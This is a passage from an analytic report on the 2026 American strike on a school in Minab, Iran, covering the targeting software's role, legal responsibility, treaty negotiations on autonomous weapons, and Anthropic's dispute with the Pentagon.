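A mislabelled target also seems to have led to the worst known mistake of the Iran war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings or named anyone responsible.

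### The strike on the school in Minab

The school stood on the same block as buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Navy, on a site that was once part of the Navy's base, according to a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and that satellite pictures from 2017 show an outdoor play area. An analyst with a recent picture could therefore have seen that part of the old base had changed.

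Saturday is a working day in Iran, so the children were in class when the war began. Staff decided late in the morning to close the school and called parents, but many had not arrived when missiles began to hit the block at about 11:22. Accounts differ on when the second missile struck. Some witnesses say the principal had time to move surviving pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile then hit.

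On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran for the strike on an Iranian school. Four days later, news organisations reported that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States at fault. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the full investigation would include everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. The investigation's findings reached US Central Command, which ran the war, in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed more study.

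Congress and the press found this unconvincing. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press report in which an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Lawmakers demanded that month that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections. By comparison, after an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in October 2015, killing 42 people, the Pentagon published a redacted investigation within seven months.

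The death toll varies by source. OPB reported in March that at least 165 civilians had died, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a figure of at least 175 people. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, a total of 182, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A UN letter in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Since 168 appears both as the number of children and as the total, somebody probably mislabelled it. The mission's figure is probably the best, because it followed months of work to identify remains and nearly matches a later Iranian count of 156.

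### What went wrong, and how much of it is known

The fullest account of the causes is Bloomberg's September report on the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, based on interviews with people involved in the inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System, the targeting software, recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to compile target lists from hours to minutes.

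CNN had already reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them to save time. If so, the software that recommended the site also gave staff a reason to doubt it.

Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon started a programme in 2022 that included mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Their judgement covers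 many strikes and doesn't prove that a larger team would have caught this one.

David Petraeus said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. His opinion fits Bloomberg's description of software that informed a human process. A human decision would not fully settle who was responsible, though, because a person who approves a target labelled "naval base" has not decided to attack a school.

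| Claim about the strike | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles hit a working school during the day | Video, satellite images, survivors, the UN mission | Established |
| The missiles were American | The UN mission; officials describing the Pentagon's inquiry | Very strong, though Washington had not formally accepted blame |
| Records still listed the site as military | Officials, in several news reports | Reported consistently |
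| Maven recommended the site | People involved in the inquiry, to Bloomberg | Reported; the inquiry is unpublished |
| Staff ignored alerts about old data | Three sources, to CNN | Reported; the inquiry is unpublished |
| A person made the final decision | Petraeus; consistent with Bloomberg | Probable, but nobody has named the person |

The software's contribution is harder to judge. The building was mislabelled before the war, and a planner working by hand from the same record might have chosen it too. Maven probably sped up the process, removing hours in which somebody might have looked at a new picture, and made the choice look like a considered recommendation. Calling Minab an AI mistake excuses the people who kept the records too easily, but the speed with which their error was acted on also matters.

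Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares each record with the latest images could well detect a new wall or a football pitch. But if CNN's sources are right, the staff already had alerts. Another alert will help only if it blocks the strike until someone resolves it.

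The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". It concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and that US forces acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The finding concerns the United States as a whole and does not establish which individuals, if any, were reckless.

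### The responsibility gap

Philosophers foresaw a harder case, in which nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this in a 2004 article on machines that learn. We usually hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they could foresee and control them. A manufacturer can foresee what a fixed program will do, but a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator knows what those rules are. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept harms for which it can't fairly blame anyone.

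Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for each death, and asked who that could be if an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who were surrendering. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, and they didn't write the reasons for its choice. The commander who sent it did not order the killing and could not have predicted it. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it. Sparrow therefore thought it wrong to use such weapons, much as it is wrong to send children into battle when they cannot answer for what they do.

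Minab doesn't fit this argument. On the reported facts, people could foresee that old records go out of date and had the means to check them. Responsibility was hard to assign because so many people were involved: analysts who never updated the file, staff who dismissed the alerts, officials who cut the civilian-harm team, and a commander who approved the list. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Each person can truthfully say that the strike also depended on someone else's mistake, so an institution can end up punishing nobody even though many people did something wrong.

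The gap is also smaller than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. A commander who releases a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict has still chosen to release it. If tests show that a drone mistakes one civilian lorry in 20 for a bridging truck, the commander who sends it down a busy road can't predict which lorries it will hit, but knows roughly how many. A gap remains only when a system that was carefully tested and used within its limits fails in a way nobody had reason to expect. Such accidents already happen with ordinary weapons, for example when a well-made missile's fin breaks. Learning systems could make them more common and harder to tell apart from carelessness.

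### Commanders, companies and states

Lawyers often propose filling this gap with command responsibility, the rule that a superior is guilty of subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The rule was made for people and suits machines badly, because a drone can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander's own decision to use the system was criminal, which generally requires intent or at least recklessness. After the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, the Pentagon found that some personnel had broken the law of war, but said the violations were not war crimes because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

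Negligence is easier to prove. A simple test compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose that one in 2,000 targets is actually a school, and that hitting it would kill 150 people. Checking the records of 2,000 targets at 14.4 minutes each takes 480 hours, or two days for the team of 20 reviewers in the earlier example, and saves 150 lives on average. These numbers are invented, but the check would still be worth doing if schools were a hundred times rarer. The United States chose the day the war began, so it is hard to argue that it didn't have two days for the check.

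The same test applies to a company that sells a forecasting system without trying it against decoys, or an office that buys one without asking whether this was done. But in the United States, the victims would have great trouble suing. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* generally shields a military contractor from liability for a design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew of. Courts also reject most claims that arise from combat. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the victims' families sued the US government and the companies that built the ship's air-defence system, but a federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992.

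Buyers' negligence may become easier to trace inside the Pentagon. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes the new command as the military's twelfth combatant command. It is to both buy robots and use them, so its commander could not blame a separate purchasing office for a system that was never properly tested. But the commander would also have the most to lose from an honest test report.

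In principle, state responsibility closes much of the gap in accountability because it doesn't require finding a guilty individual. A 1907 Hague convention, to which the United States is a party, makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. The state is responsible whether an officer, a contractor's code or both selected the target, as long as its armed forces launched the attack.

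Enforcement is the weak point. Iran took the *Vincennes* case to the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. They settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability. The United States announced in 2018 that it was leaving the treaty, so Iran can't use it to bring a case over Minab. Victims' families can't sue the United States themselves in any international court.

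### War torts

In 2016 Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be strictly liable for such "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim money, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Under strict liability, victims must prove the harm and its cause but not that anyone was at fault. In a 2022 article Crootof extended the idea to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks.

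The proposal would let families in the Minab case claim compensation without waiting for the Pentagon to decide who should have checked the file. It would also give governments a financial reason to check, because a state that had to pay for every civilian it killed would have to consider at least part of that harm when deciding whether to strike.

Automatic compensation faces two serious objections, and the political one is much stronger than the moral one. States that refuse a treaty on autonomous weapons are unlikely to agree to pay automatically for the harm they cause in war, and a rich state might treat the payments as the price of using an error-prone system. Sparrow would add that money doesn't answer the moral question, since a family may want somebody to admit having done wrong. But a state can pay at once and still investigate who was at fault.

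### When the mistake is a forecast

Investigators at Minab could establish that the building was a school. If the defender in the border example burns the bridging trucks to prevent an attack, investigators may find no comparable fact about whether the enemy was going to attack, because the soldiers on the road may not have received orders yet and their commander may not have decided. If no attack follows, the defender can claim that the strike prevented one, and the enemy can deny that it planned one.

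Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981 caused a dispute of this kind. Israel said it had prevented an Iraqi bomb, while the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing delayed Iraq's weapons programme or made it secret and accelerated it, even though they have since had access to Iraqi scientists and documents. The defender at the border would not have comparable evidence for years.

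Responsibility is hard to assign even when the forecasts are good. Suppose a defender strikes ten times, each time on a perfectly calibrated 88 per cent forecast that the enemy will attack. On average, 1.2 of the strikes hit an enemy who was not going to attack, and the chance that at least one did is 72 per cent (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The defender's government could be fairly sure that it had attacked people without cause but unable to say which ones. A court that required proof that a particular strike was unjustified would find for the government in all ten cases.

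After a pre-emptive strike, an inquiry may be unable to establish whether the predicted attack was coming. None of the usual ways of assigning responsibility handles this well. Strict liability requires showing that the strike was a mistake, unless the state pays compensation for every pre-emptive strike, right or wrong. Negligence works better because it concerns what people did beforehand. Investigators can still ask whether anyone had tested the forecast or looked for a decoy, and whether moving a second battalion would have been enough. People who design or approve such systems should expect others to judge them on those questions.

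### Attacking the brigade during a war

International humanitarian law governs how both sides fight in a war, whoever started it. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. During a war the brigade's soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to an army, even while asleep or driving home, unless they are surrendering or incapacitated by wounds. The bridging trucks are also lawful targets, so the forecast of a southern attack doesn't affect whether the defender may attack the soldiers or the trucks.

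Forecasts matter more for objects that look civilian. An object can become a military objective through its "purpose", which lawyers understand as its intended future use. A civilian ferry that the brigade plans to use for its tanks could therefore qualify before any tank is aboard. In principle a prediction can help to show that plan, but the attacker must have real grounds for believing the plan exists, and must treat the ferry as civilian if doubt remains. The rule for people is stricter, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If software predicts a 90 per cent chance that a civilian mechanic will join the fighting next week, that does not make it lawful to kill the mechanic today.

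Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no formula for weighing the two. But if the advantage exists only when the brigade attacks in the south, it counts for less when the forecast gives a 62 per cent chance of that than when it is certain. The defender must also count the cyber attack's foreseeable side effects, such as a hospital losing fuel.

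The duty to take precautions matters most for Minab. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that it isn't. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A careless failure to check is enough for a state to break this rule, even if no individual committed a war crime. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines the available evidence for violations. The reported alerts would be very damaging for the United States, because it is hard to argue that a check was infeasible when the military's own software had prompted users to make one.

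In the brigade example, the second look by drone is feasible if it takes minutes and the trucks need hours to reach the river. The duty to cancel also affects design, because a drone that nobody can recall after launch may be unlawful on a road where civilians could appear, unless it can recognise them and turn away.

### Attacking it before a war

If the countries are still at peace, the soldiers are not lawful targets merely because they wear uniforms. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that the defender must wait until the attack has begun. Many others, and several governments, accept that a state may act against an imminent attack.

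The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A 62 per cent forecast for the following day fails this test, because the defender has time to deliberate and could guard the southern road instead.

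By this standard, better prediction makes a first strike harder to justify, because it gives the defender more time for diplomacy or defence. Supporters of pre-emption prefer to ask whether the defender has one last chance to prevent the attack. The United States has used a version of this test, mainly against terrorist groups. Under this test a long-range forecast could matter, for instance if the brigade could not be stopped once it crossed the river. But the test still requires good evidence that the enemy has decided to attack, and the defender cannot get that from truck movements that may be part of an exercise.

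If a machine launched the first strike, the people behind it would still be subject to the law. Somebody would have chosen the threshold for attacking, connected the forecast to the drones and left the connection on during a crisis. Starting an unlawful war is a crime for political and military leaders, and a prosecutor would naturally examine their decision to delegate. Intent would be harder to prove than if a president had ordered the strike directly.

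### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires every weapon it covers to allow human judgement, but it exempts some from review by senior officials. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt, as are semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

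A predictive hunter-killer system that attacked without approval would need the reviews. If an officer tapped "approve" for each target, the developers could argue that the system was semi-autonomous and therefore exempt, even if the officer knew little or nothing about the forecast.

President Trump's deadline for updating the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive passed in September 2026, and no revised text appears to be public. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them, and blames the confusion on a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Even a perfect definition would not give victims a right to compensation when the directive is violated, because the directive is a set of internal instructions.

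### The UN votes and the Geneva conference

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, but the resolution doesn't bind states. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in an Assembly committee to call for negotiations on an "instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained, according to Løvold (2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had supported the 2023 resolution.

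The negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they restrict. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference. They had before them a proposal from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, to negotiate a protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 a.m., the text still included a commitment to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes as a supporter of a treaty,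 but the final text supports the article's main point. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), an expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists 98 states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. China has favoured banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it defined these as lethal weapons that no human can stop once started and that learn and expand their own abilities, a definition so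 narrow that few armies would want to build a weapon that meets it. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. In August, its president and the UN secretary-general had warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that they saw the November conference as the clearest route to binding rules.

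*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limiting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. Under these rules, an autonomous drone could hunt bridging trucks on one stretch of road for 20 minutes, but it could not hunt the brigade's soldiers. The paper points to the convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can outlaw a weapon before it spreads. That precedent is encouraging, but blinding lasers were easier to ban because armies had little use for them, while they have a great deal of use for autonomous drones.

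Supporters could write a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either agreement. A new treaty might still stigmatize the weapons and influence arms exporters, but it would not bind those two countries, which did the most to weaken the Geneva text.

Any of these treaties would also miss a failure like the one at Minab, because they concern autonomous weapons and a person apparently approved the target there. To cover such failures, negotiators would have to add requirements for decision-support software, such as re-checking old data or letting independent reviewers stop a strike. Most governments would find these more intrusive than rules about drones, because they would regulate the daily work of military headquarters.

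### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments were deadlocked, one supplier, Anthropic, set its own limits. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude ran on classified networks. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, in line with its January strategy, and Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

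Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but said the department had not accepted.

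The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it had no wish to use AI weapons without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do within the law. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and commanders need to know that a tool will work in an emergency the contract doesn't cover. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the example of a missile attack that leaves no time to consult the supplier.

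When the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

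The Pentagon has the better argument about who should decide. A democracy should not depend on a contractor's conscience for its rules of war. But a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the government can buy from someone else. Punishing the supplier for refusing goes much further than ending the contract. The Pentagon's answer about reliability missed the point, because a model can be too unreliable for a lawful use.

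OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The published terms barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause may forbid little, because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack and the department can rewrite the directive.

Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons also had a large gap, because it did not cover software that helps staff compile a target list for a person to approve, however little that person checks. The Iran war began the day after the deadline, and news organisations reported that the military was still using Claude through Maven. No published account establishes that Claude had any part in choosing the school.

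The dispute helps in assigning responsibility, because a maker's written warning that its model is unfit for a purpose makes it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the failure. A buyer who ignores the warning takes on most of the blame.

### The records an inquiry would need

Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, argues that the law of armed conflict demands taking the Minab strike seriously, to learn from it and prevent the next failure. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) calls it the worst case of civilian harm from US operations in decades. Investigators of such a strike need to reconstruct what information the system and the people had at the time of the decision. If the log stores only the final target and the officer's name, that officer would be held responsible for everyone else's mistakes.

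| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and date | Whether the data were old, copied or false |
| The exact version of each model and its settings | Whether the same inputs produce the same result again |
| The whole forecast, including rejected courses of action | Whether a southern attack was ever much likelier than an exercise |
| The alarm threshold and the assumed cost of a mistake, with the name of the person who set them | Whose judgement the software applied |
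| What the screen showed, including warnings and who dismissed them | What the approving officer could have known |
| How long each reviewer spent, and the judgement each wrote down before seeing the software's label | Whether the approval was a real check |
| Orders, weapon logs and video from before and after the strike | Whether anyone could have called it off |
| Test reports and suppliers' warnings | Whether the buyer knew about the flaw |

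The Pentagon wants to adopt new models so quickly that the one that made a forecast in February may be gone by summer. Keeping a frozen copy takes some storage space, but without it an expert can't test whether the model would have changed its recommendation if the date in the file had been correct.

Records should also include the forecasts on which nobody acted, which a strike log would leave out. Only for these can the defender see what the enemy does without interference. Suppose that on 50 occasions the system gives an 88 per cent chance that a column will take a certain road, and the defender does nothing. About 44 of the columns should take it. If only 35 do, the system's probabilities are clearly too high, and an inquiry into a strike based on another 88 per cent forecast has evidence of negligence, even though it will never learn what that column would have done. The comparison is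 imperfect because commanders tend to act on the most alarming cases.

The files also need protection against tampering. Each entry can carry a digital fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so that if anyone changes or deletes an entry, every later fingerprint no longer matches. An office outside the chain of command should receive a copy of each entry as it is made, and members of Congress with security clearances should be able to read the copies without permission from the commanders under investigation.
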